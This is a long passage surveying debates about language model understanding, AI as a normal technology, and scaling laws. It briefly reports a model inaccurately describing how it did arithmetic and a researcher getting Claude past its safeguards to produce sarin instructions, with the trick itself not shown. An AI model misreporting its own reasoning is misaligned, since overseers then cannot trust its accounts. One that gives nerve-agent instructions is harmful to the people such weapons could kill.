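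Underwood (2021) had already objected, in *latent spaces of culture*, that historians find meaning in many things no single author intended, such as genres, nursery rhymes and folktale motifs. The 2026 lecture offers a partial answer, drawing on the philosopher Paul Ricœur's view that writing stretches the tie between speaker and words without breaking it. Nursery rhymes came from people, and so, less directly, did most of a model's training data. How close the tie must be for words to have meaning seems to depend partly on how we choose to use the word "meaning", and experiments on models are unlikely to settle it.

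Some of Bender's statements can be tested. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, call AI products "probabilistic automation systems" and deny that these systems answer questions or make mistakes. *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, in The Student Life, reports a lecture in which she went further, saying that when a model's output is correct, it is "just by chance", and comparing the model to a Magic 8 Ball. Taken literally, this is false, because a model's answers, unlike the toy's, depend on the question, and on many subjects they are right far more often than guesses would be. A more charitable reading is that pre-training favours likely text whether or not it is true, but this doesn't apply to reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

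It is more useful to ask the questions Bender recommends for any such product: what goes in and what comes out, whether the input contains enough information to produce an accurate output, and how anyone checked. A photograph doesn't contain enough information for software to detect criminality. But all of these questions can have good answers for a protein-folding model, whose usefulness to biologists Bender doesn't dispute, and for a language model on some tasks.

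### Marcus on world models

Marcus argues in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025) that language models lack world models, an argument that doesn't depend on a theory of meaning. By world models he means lasting internal records of some part of the world that a system updates as things change. An ant keeps a running record of where it is, so it can walk straight home after wandering. A chess program records which piece is on which square. Nobody can point to the place in a language model that holds everything it has learned about a particular person. Marcus thinks the model reconstructs such facts from fragments each time, with results that vary with the wording of the question. ChatGPT once described Harry Shearer, an American actor, as British, although Wikipedia correctly says he was born in Los Angeles.

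Chess is Marcus's main example, because the rules are fixed and the training data must contain them many times. Models can play the opening from familiarity, since thousands of web pages repeat the same moves. By the middle of a game the position is usually new, and models start to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then tried to make that jump in a game. In 2025 Mathieu Acher, a French computer scientist, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and got it to make illegal moves after four moves in one game and six in another.

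Marcus sees the same weakness outside games. Anthropic let Claude run a small shop, and an employee asked why Claude gave staff a discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claude praised the point and said it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Models have changed a great deal since o3, but at least some leading ones still sometimes make illegal chess moves on a test called ChessBench, according to *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (2026), a blog post from July. The post is a weak source and credits its summary to Claude. Most of the illegal moves disappear when the tester supplies a list of the legal ones. So the models can choose reasonable moves, but they lack either a reliable record of the board or the ability to work out from it what the rules permit, and the test doesn't show which.

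### Combining networks with symbols

Marcus's remedy is "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and data structures. Stockfish, the leading chess program, works this way. A neural network evaluates positions, while conventional code tracks the board, generates the legal moves and searches through them. In a New York Times essay, summarised by Simanaitis (2025) in *Rethinking A.I. Part 2*, Marcus calls for proper world models, some built-in core knowledge, and different tools for different problems. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, reject the idea that "scaling is all you need". They call neurosymbolic methods the most promising route to systems that combine pattern recognition with sound reasoning, but admit that the label covers many different designs.

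There is some historical reason for caution about this remedy. According to Quanta Magazine, a program of the late 1960s called SHRDLU answered questions about blocks on a table by consulting a hand-built model of them. Such models couldn't cope with more realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them. The idea revived with networks that learned their own internal approximations.

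The two camps have also become harder to tell apart. A language model that runs code or looks things up in a database is already a kind of hybrid, though Marcus calls tools such as web search only a partial workaround. Some of the mathematical proofs that AI produced in autumn 2026 came with a version that conventional software could check step by step. Marcus could reasonably count that as support for hybrids, but it gives less support to his doubts about the neural network, which had to find the proof.

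### What a failure proves

Grzankowski and colleagues use the term "robustness strategy" for inferring from a model's failure that it lacks an ability. The argument is that a model with a given capability should succeed at every type of task for which that capability is enough. If it fails at one of them, the capability is no longer the best explanation of its successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

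How much a model's failure counts against its ability to reason depends on what else could explain the failure. Models had trouble with the letters in "strawberry" because of the way they receive text. Other failures resemble human lapses. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people often answer two, forgetting that it was Noah. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon then says, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, but models gave the same answer when the story was changed so that the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that nobody concludes from the Moses question that people can't reason.

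They also ask how different a new question has to be before success on it counts. Changing the names in a familiar puzzle isn't enough, because a model could have memorised the pattern. But people also rely on practice and familiar wording, so a rule against any resemblance to earlier problems would disqualify them too.

These replies support the claim that models can reason, but they give less support for relying on them. People's lapses are familiar, and hospitals and airlines use checklists and second signatures to guard against them. A model can fail where no person of comparable skill would, and that is enough for Marcus's practical argument. The argument would be stronger with failure rates. A collection of absurd answers shows that a kind of error is possible, but a buyer also needs to know whether it happens once in ten attempts or once in a million.

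*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study by Apple researchers, shows how hard it is to interpret even a controlled failure. Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles of adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain number of disks, accuracy fell to zero. The models reasoned less as the puzzles approached that point, and giving them the solution method didn't help. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus took the Tower of Hanoi result as a reason not to entrust infrastructure to such systems.

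The puzzle takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks, which is 255 moves for eight disks and 4,095 for twelve. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would finish eight disks about 77% of the time and twelve disks less than 2% of the time. A small, steady error rate can therefore cause a steep collapse without any sudden loss of understanding. Critics added that the models had to write out every move, when a short program would have solved the puzzle. Neither point explains why the models cut their reasoning short, and the second somewhat supports Marcus, because a program is an explicit symbolic procedure.

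### What training history proves

The other strategy that Grzankowski and colleagues examine is to appeal to how a model came to behave as it does. In one version, we don't need to credit the model with understanding because next-token prediction, or matrix multiplication, already explains what it does. But explanations at different levels don't usually compete. A neuroscientist can describe someone's decision in terms of firing neurons without showing that the person decided nothing. Predicting the next token also involves many different tasks. Continuing "2 + 2 =" correctly is simple arithmetic, and finishing a syllogism correctly is simple logic. A model might do either from memory or by calculation, and we can't tell which from its training objective.

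In the dispute about ability, the most damaging reply to "it only predicts the next token" is that the claim fits every possible result. It is equally compatible with a model that fails a reworded problem and one that solves it. The hypothesis that the model matches superficial patterns does predict failure, but it needs separate evidence.

Bender's argument belongs to the second version, in which a system with the wrong history can't understand. She argues that a model can't have learned to communicate because it never took part in real communication. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a system might learn to represent people's intentions because doing so helps it predict what they write. They think this is especially plausible when developers train a model against an estimate of what human raters prefer. Their reply shows only that a model's history doesn't rule this out.

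### The mimicry objection

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, accuses sceptics of a double standard. He begins with Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston whose poems printers refused to believe were hers. By his account, eighteen prominent Bostonians examined her in 1772 and vouched for her authorship. Thomas Jefferson still called the poems "below the dignity of criticism". Gilestro says that the moral situations aren't comparable, but he finds the reasoning alike. In both cases, the judge defines real intelligence so that the candidate can't qualify and then dismisses every success as imitation.

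Gilestro finds the same pattern in complaints about training data. He argues that critics treat a model's exposure to such material as evidence against it, though nobody discounts a lawyer's knowledge because it came from books. He adds that a model is far smaller than its training data, so it can't simply be a table of stored answers.

The objection works against anyone who would not count any performance as evidence. It doesn't apply to Bender and Koller's original story, which named a task that the octopus would fail. Later versions, in which no text from a machine could mean anything, are more open to it. The objection doesn't apply to Marcus's argument either, because a model that stopped making illegal moves and inventing facts would be evidence against that argument.

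There is also a respectable reason for treating the same score differently when a machine gets it. Bar examiners care about a candidate's answers mainly because people who can answer the questions usually have other skills that a lawyer needs. That inference rests on long experience with people, and it may not carry over to a machine with a very different mixture of strengths. An exam is also a poor measure of a student who has already seen the paper. A model may have seen many papers in training, and it can memorise parts of them even though it is smaller than its training data. Bender and colleagues noted that people had extracted personal information from language models, and that larger models were more vulnerable to this. So the double standard is fair as a demand for better tests, but not as a reason to reject the results of any test.

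### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers have also looked inside networks and found evidence for both sides. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A second program could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to suit the altered board, so it was evidently using the representation. In mid-2025 Marcus called this the only solid case he had seen of a generative system that reliably maintains a full model of even modest complexity.

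Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, activity representing Texas contributed to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced that activity with activity representing California, the answer became Sacramento. When the model wrote rhyming verse, candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before it began the line that would end with one. These look like intermediate steps and planning, which a system that only stitched phrases together wouldn't need. But the method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The researchers also found that the model misdescribed how it added two numbers. It estimated the rough size of the sum and separately worked out the last digit, but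 when asked, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues have produced some of the best evidence for the deflationists. In 2024 they trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks gave valid directions almost every time, but the map implied by those directions contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn't Have a Coherent Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, concluded that even the best models can fail unexpectedly on similar tasks.

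In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, to see whether it would draw on anything like Newton's law of gravitation. Its answers implied a nonsensical law that changed with the sample of solar systems.

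The Othello, taxi and orbit networks were all small and narrow, so they aren't direct evidence of what a leading model of late 2026 contains. They do show that a network trained only on sequences can build a working model of what produced them, but can also predict them almost perfectly without one. An outsider can tell which has happened by testing the network with road closures or other changes that a memorised route can't accommodate, but not from good performance on familiar cases.

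### If a capable system only imitates

If Bender is right that a model means nothing by what it produces, however capable it becomes, someone still has to be accountable for its output. A surveyor who signs a report can explain it, correct it and lose a licence over it. A model can't take on that responsibility, so a person or company has to. Marcus's advice about testing also still applies. If excellent work on one task is weak evidence about the next, a hospital that wants to use a model for prescriptions has to test it on prescriptions, including unusual ones, however well it has done in mathematics.

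The octopus argument doesn't show that language models' abilities have a ceiling. It concerns what a model can learn from form alone, and developers now also train models with images, running code and rewards for correct answers. Even for models trained only on text, the argument never established how much they could do with a good enough grasp of form.

A language model that only imitates is not necessarily safe, and Marcus thinks its lack of understanding makes it less so. Claude's standing instructions forbade it to help with chemical weapons, yet the researcher Adam Gleave reported that a simple trick could get it to produce pages of instructions for making sarin, a nerve agent. Marcus attributes this to the model's inability to relate the words of its instructions to a model of biology or of the conversation it is having. If he is right, the lack of understanding weakened the safeguard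 but didn't prevent the model from producing the instructions for sarin.

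## The case that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that more capable models will suddenly transform the economy or escape human control. Their deflationist conclusions don't rely on any weakness in language models. They use the word "normal" to describe present AI, to forecast its foreseeable future, and to recommend that people treat it as a tool they can and should control. They consider this forecast the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

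The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written in mid-2025, disputes six of the essay's claims. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, in a loop that would remove most of the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often after firms, professions and laws have changed to accommodate it. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and most of the economic effect comes at the end.

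The main example for this view is electricity. Factory owners first tried replacing the steam engine with electric power and leaving everything else alone, which gained them little. Productivity statistics hardly showed the benefits for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The benefits came once owners had rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

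Diffusion is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour in order to make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. A more complex tool for predicting sepsis, from the medical software company Epic, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors already knew about.

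The AI Futures Project replies that this evidence comes from the most cautious adopters, whereas the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital may need months of meetings to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week. A general-purpose chatbot needs almost no integration, so people can adopt it without their employer's help and sometimes against workplace rules.

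Narayanan and Kapoor had already questioned figures of this kind, noting that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. That's fair, but the share of users is no better a measure, because the 76% includes both doctors who changed a treatment because of ChatGPT's answer and doctors who tried it and ignored the answer.

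The two sides also disagree about whose adoption of AI matters most. The AI Futures Project cares most about AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and are unusually good at using AI, so the barriers that slow adoption in hospitals hardly apply to them. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, more than a year earlier than *AI 2027* had supposed. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so they do not address this part of the argument.

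In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan calls the last stage "adaptation" and says it has barely started, even in software. He also says deployment is slow partly because agents are unreliable. An agent that scores 70% on a test might complete the same 70% of tasks every time, or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten. A business could give the first agent the tasks it can do, but would have little use for the second. The benchmarks his team examined gave both the same score. The team therefore measured consistency, robustness to small changes, agents' ability to tell whether they had succeeded, and how easily their failures could be reversed. Across models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose steeply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. This is stronger evidence for the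 essay's position than the sepsis tool, because it concerns the systems that people are now trying to deploy.

### Learning from the world

The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, as better software allowed more realistic driving, which supplied better data. But that took more than two decades, because developers couldn't safely let an unproven car practise everywhere at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever errors have serious consequences and simulation is poor. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, and learning about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies won't let anyone scale up at will.

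The AI Futures Project objects that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, sometimes in ten or twenty hours at the wheel. On its view, the delay reflects how inefficiently current systems learn from data, and that efficiency could improve, even beyond the human level. A more efficient learner might also gain a good deal of social knowledge from the several hundred million conversations ChatGPT has each day.

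Teenagers can learn to drive quickly, but developers also have to show that a system is safe. Americans suffer roughly one road death for every 100 million miles driven. To be 95% confident that its cars do no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death, no matter how quickly the cars learned to drive. (At the human rate, the chance of driving that far without a death is e⁻³, or about 5%.) Simulations and data on minor crashes can shorten the process, but greater intelligence doesn't remove the need for testing. Narayanan makes a similar point about medicine, where trials can require thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. The AI Futures Project suggests that a superhuman system could persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. That might speed up approval, but researchers would still have to find out what a drug does to patients over time.

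These limits apply much less to research on AI itself, where a program can run many of the experiments. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that automation of this research would increase gradually, and they suspected that researchers concentrate on popular ideas and neglect others. The AI Futures Project agrees that the increase would be gradual but thinks this offers little comfort, because gradual change can still be dangerously steep. In his keynote, Narayanan says he considers the framework correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, for instance through AI that improves itself. He argues that even this wouldn't put everyone out of work at once, because the barriers to economic change lie outside the laboratory.

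### Whether superintelligence means anything

Narayanan and Kapoor regard "superintelligence", as people usually conceive it, as incoherent. They argue that the important concept is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Human biology has hardly changed since prehistory, but tools and knowledge have made people enormously more powerful. They see AI as one more tool, so they think the right comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. They concede that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they attribute this to speed and think few real tasks are like it. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because they believe people are already close to the limit that chance imposes on both tasks.

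The AI Futures Project answers the conceptual point with a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which purports to prove that no machine could be larger than a human. Size can mean height, weight or volume, and these measures can give different rankings, but a jumbo jet is still plainly larger than a person. The group also points out that the apparent limit of human forecasting keeps rising. An observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the limit. Researchers later found superforecasters who did better, and then ways of combining forecasts that did better still. The group argues that it would be a strange coincidence if the current record were the highest possible.

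Narayanan's 2026 example of a hard limit is the weather, which chaos makes impossible to predict precisely a year ahead. He thinks a surprising number of tasks resemble weather prediction, and that people are already more or less at the limits. The example only partly supports him, because computers took forecasting far beyond what unaided people could do before chaos became the main obstacle. Narayanan could reply that the computer is the meteorologist's tool, but a person with a tool outperforms the tool alone only if the person contributes something. In chess the person contributes almost nothing, and the useful question is how many other kinds of work will become like chess. For a given job, an experiment can test whether an expert still contributes by comparing AI alone with an expert who uses it.

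### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who has powerful AI. They consider nonproliferation unenforceable because the know-how is already widespread and costs keep falling, and they warn that a society that relies on it will be exposed when a model leaks. They would put defences where attacks happen. For example, email filters and browser protections do more against fraudulent email than a model that refuses to write emails. They expect companies to control AI agents with familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring and giving each program access only to what it needs.

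The AI Futures Project thinks such controls are valuable while AI is near human level but would fail against something much more capable. It compares relying on them to using a good password to defend against the Mossad. Intelligence agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about the loyalty of their own staff. The group also rejects the essay's classification of catastrophic misalignment as "speculative", a label for risks that may turn out to be zero. It recalls that in early March 2020 some people put off worrying about the new coronavirus because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions.

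In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, published in May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted half of the case. He agreed that AI's effects on jobs had been slow, but thought its risks abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that restrictions would gain at most a few months, because models that anyone can download follow closely behind the best closed ones. They added that security software has been "superhuman" at finding certain flaws for years, and that free access to it ended up helping defenders.

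The reply also makes a major concession that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Taking forty years to rearrange factories may protect jobs, but it doesn't slow down a criminal with a laptop. The reassurance about misuse therefore depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, and on whether governments invest in resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan call this investment underwhelming so far and name schools, hospitals and power grids among the places at real risk.

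### Models as cultural technologies

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, whose fields are political science, psychology, statistics and sociology, make a related argument in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in Science in 2025. They argue that large models are a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies are, and that it is a mistake to think of them mainly as intelligent agents. A market condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into a price without being a person, and a language model does something similar with text.

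Farrell and Shalizi discuss the comparison with bureaucracy in *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight Institute. According to the essay's summary, AGI does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the picture of AI as a separate species, but their argument is mostly about speed, and it could hold even if models turned out to be agents. The view of AI as a cultural technology makes no particular forecast about speed. Print and markets transformed societies, sometimes violently, so a cultural technology needn't be slow or mild in its effects. The view's advantage is that it directs attention to matters that capability tests leave out, such as whose knowledge a model condenses, what it loses in the process and who controls access to the result. It fits less well when developers reward a model for proofs or programs that work, since the model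 can then find solutions that nobody had written down. It is also less useful for understanding an agent that pursues a task for hours by itself, since earlier cultural technologies such as library catalogues don't do this.

### Evidence from software

Software is a good test of the argument about stages, because programmers adopted AI early and face few regulations. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users were using AI privately. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Developers who had adopted all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of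 code and made 180% more "commits", or saved sets of changes, but they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a "weak-link" model, in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified, single-stage version with equal weights shows how strong this effect is. If *X* is the code supplied and *H* the human effort of reviewing and finishing it, both starting at 1, then output is

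Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling both code and human effort doubles output. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (June 2026) present the study as support for what they call the "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". In this account, AI compresses the middle layer, writing the code, but people still have to decide what to build, check the product and answer for it. (They pair the 30% rise in releases with an eightfold rise in code, but in the study the eightfold rise belongs to agents that work alongside the developer, which raised releases by 20%.) They argue that better models won't remove the outer layers, because somebody has to be accountable and society can insist that it be a person.

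The study supports the existence of a bottleneck but doesn't show that it is permanent. Autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and the newer agents that work alongside developers raised them by 20%. Demirer and colleagues say the future effect depends partly on whether AI can produce code that needs less review or take over more of the later stages. They couldn't observe most software that companies write for their own use.

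Their data on four app marketplaces support the normal-technology view more strongly. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need time to find them.

The evidence on jobs is similar. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that file mass-layoff notices to tick a box if AI was involved. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% because of AI they had already put in place. But AI can also reduce employment without layoffs, if firms hire fewer people. Federal Reserve economists whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more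 slowly than it would have without AI. If that lasted five years, there would be roughly 14% fewer of these jobs than otherwise.

### Evidence from the wider economy

American spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that this construction had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Adding the rise in share prices brings the figure to 0.6%. These estimates measure the extra demand from building AI and from wealthier shareholders. They leave out any productivity gains from using AI, so they don't measure how useful it is, although they are sometimes read that way. Furman believes that small gains are beginning to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

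*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports that adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, though most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Effects on jobs and productivity appear small so far, and the recent improvement in American productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. CSIS, a Washington think tank, doubts that the figures show a technology boom in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Measured productivity growth of about 2.5% no longer looks like a technology boom after adjustments for hours and for how intensively firms use their capacity.

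The effects could still grow. Carollo and colleagues think that large and lasting productivity gains are likely and that most of the labour market transition is yet to come. Their analysis dates mostly from June 2026, and official statistics lag behind changes in how people work.

### Which findings each side expected

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor broadly predicted the gap between code written and software released. They argued that AI would excel at self-contained coding problems but have only a modest effect on real software engineering. They also predicted that AI use would grow faster than productivity. A tripling of software releases or a sharp jump in national productivity by 2026 would have counted heavily against their theory.

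The AI Futures Project expected AI use to spread, writing in 2025 that its adoption figures were "the lowest they will ever be". The growth that Carollo and colleagues report fits this. The Project also correctly predicted that people would take up AI without waiting for their institutions. But that forecast is compatible with the normal-technology view that early use can spread quickly while reorganisation takes decades.

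Small effects on GDP so far are only weak evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecast, which depends on what AI does inside the companies that build it. Slow adoption by hospitals or law firms can't delay that work. Narayanan and Kapoor have begun testing this part of the forecast too. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026), which is based on two case studies. If agents learn to do such research well, the history of electricity will be a much poorer guide to how fast AI improves, though it may still be a good guide to how long factories and hospitals take to change.

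## The case for steep scaling

The expectation that AI agents will soon do much of AI research is part of a longer, five-step argument. First, a model's prediction error falls by a predictable amount as developers use more compute. Second, models with lower error have repeatedly shown new abilities. Third, compute and spending are still growing fast, and algorithms are still improving fast. Fourth, AI has begun to do some of the research that improves AI. Fifth, abilities should therefore keep rising steeply, perhaps more steeply than before. The first step is supported by the best measurements. The fourth would matter most if true, but much of the evidence for it is confidential.

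Company heads such as Amodei and Altman are the best-known people who argue this way, but some academics do too. Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, said in 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away but now expected it in 5 to 20, though without much confidence. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, gave a similar range that year. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argued in 2025 that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less.

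Hammond's essay for the Foundation for American Innovation contrasts "empiricists" with "extrapolators", labels that suit this dispute. Empiricists want to see an ability before planning around it, so they will always be late for something that doubles every few months. Extrapolators count the trend as evidence too, but they will miss the point at which a curve bends. Hammond sides with the extrapolators and cites a preprint in which University of Pennsylvania researchers argued that one apparently exponential trend in AI was really an S-curve about to flatten. On the day it appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the trend.

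### How error falls with compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They measured each network's *loss*, L, which is the prediction error in the scaling laws. To calculate it, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the natural logarithm, drop the minus sign, and average over many tokens. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻³, or about 5%. The loss followed three formulas:

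L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

N is the number of weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary. D is the number of tokens in the training data, and C is the compute, assuming developers divide it optimally between a bigger model and longer training. N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants that depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. Each formula applies when the other inputs are plentiful. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of a bend, although they noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero. Jared Kaplan and his co-author Dario Amodei later helped found Anthropic.

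Both sides use the third formula. Under it, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and proposed a different formula:

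L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D mean what they did before. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict with certainty what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. A, B, α and β are fitted to the experiments.

The two papers differ on how to divide compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2, and traced part of the disagreement to a training setting that Kaplan's team had held fixed. To test their advice, they trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an existing one, Gopher. Gopher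 had 280 billion weights and had trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Extrapolators can find support in this result, since a better understanding of training produced a better model without extra compute. But it also shows that a formula can fit the data closely over many orders of magnitude and still lead developers to use their compute badly.

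### Diminishing returns

Deflationists see the million-fold figure as a clear example of diminishing returns. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the exponents in the same way, noting that each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent. If a company has to multiply its spending by ten for each 11% improvement, it will run out of money before it eliminates the model's errors.

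People who expect steep progress accept the arithmetic but draw a different conclusion from it, for several reasons. One is that the inputs grow exponentially, so progress can be rapid each year even if returns per dollar diminish, as long as the funding continues. With training compute rising fivefold a year, a million-fold increase takes about 8.6 years, and better algorithms, at their recent pace, would shorten that to between four and six.

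The percentages also make the improvement look smaller than it is, because loss is a logarithm. Cutting a loss of 3 by 11% raises the typical probability of the right token from 5% to about 7%, and halving the loss raises it to 22%.

Hoffmann's formula changes the example more fundamentally. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted it to a collection of web text called C4 and found α and β of about 0.35, with E working out at 1.87. A model of Chinchilla's size, trained on as many tokens, would then have a loss of about 2.02. No amount of compute could halve that, since 1.87 of it is unavoidable and developers can reduce only about 0.16. But the reducible part shrinks much faster than Kaplan's exponent suggests. Ten times the compute, split equally between weights and text, removes a third of it, and halving it takes about 50 times the compute instead of a million times.

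How much the last 0.16 of loss matters depends on what makes it up. Most tokens in ordinary prose are easy to predict from grammar and topic, and a model learns those early. An extrapolator can argue that the remaining error is concentrated in the hard tokens, such as the answer at the end of a calculation, so that removing even a little of it requires a good deal of competence. This is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the formula, which has no term for ability. The formula is not entirely reliable for predicting loss either. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions for large training runs got worse the further those runs went beyond the compute used to fit it.

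Evidence that lower loss brings greater ability therefore has to come from testing models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, agents went from about 12% to 66%, within six percentage points of human performance. The report also contains much that supports deflationists. The best model read analogue clocks correctly 50% of the time, against 90% for people, and reviewers judged up to 42% of the questions on one widely used mathematics test to be invalid. Abilities have risen quickly as models have scaled up, but the scaling laws don't predict which abilities will come next or how unevenly they will develop.

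### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

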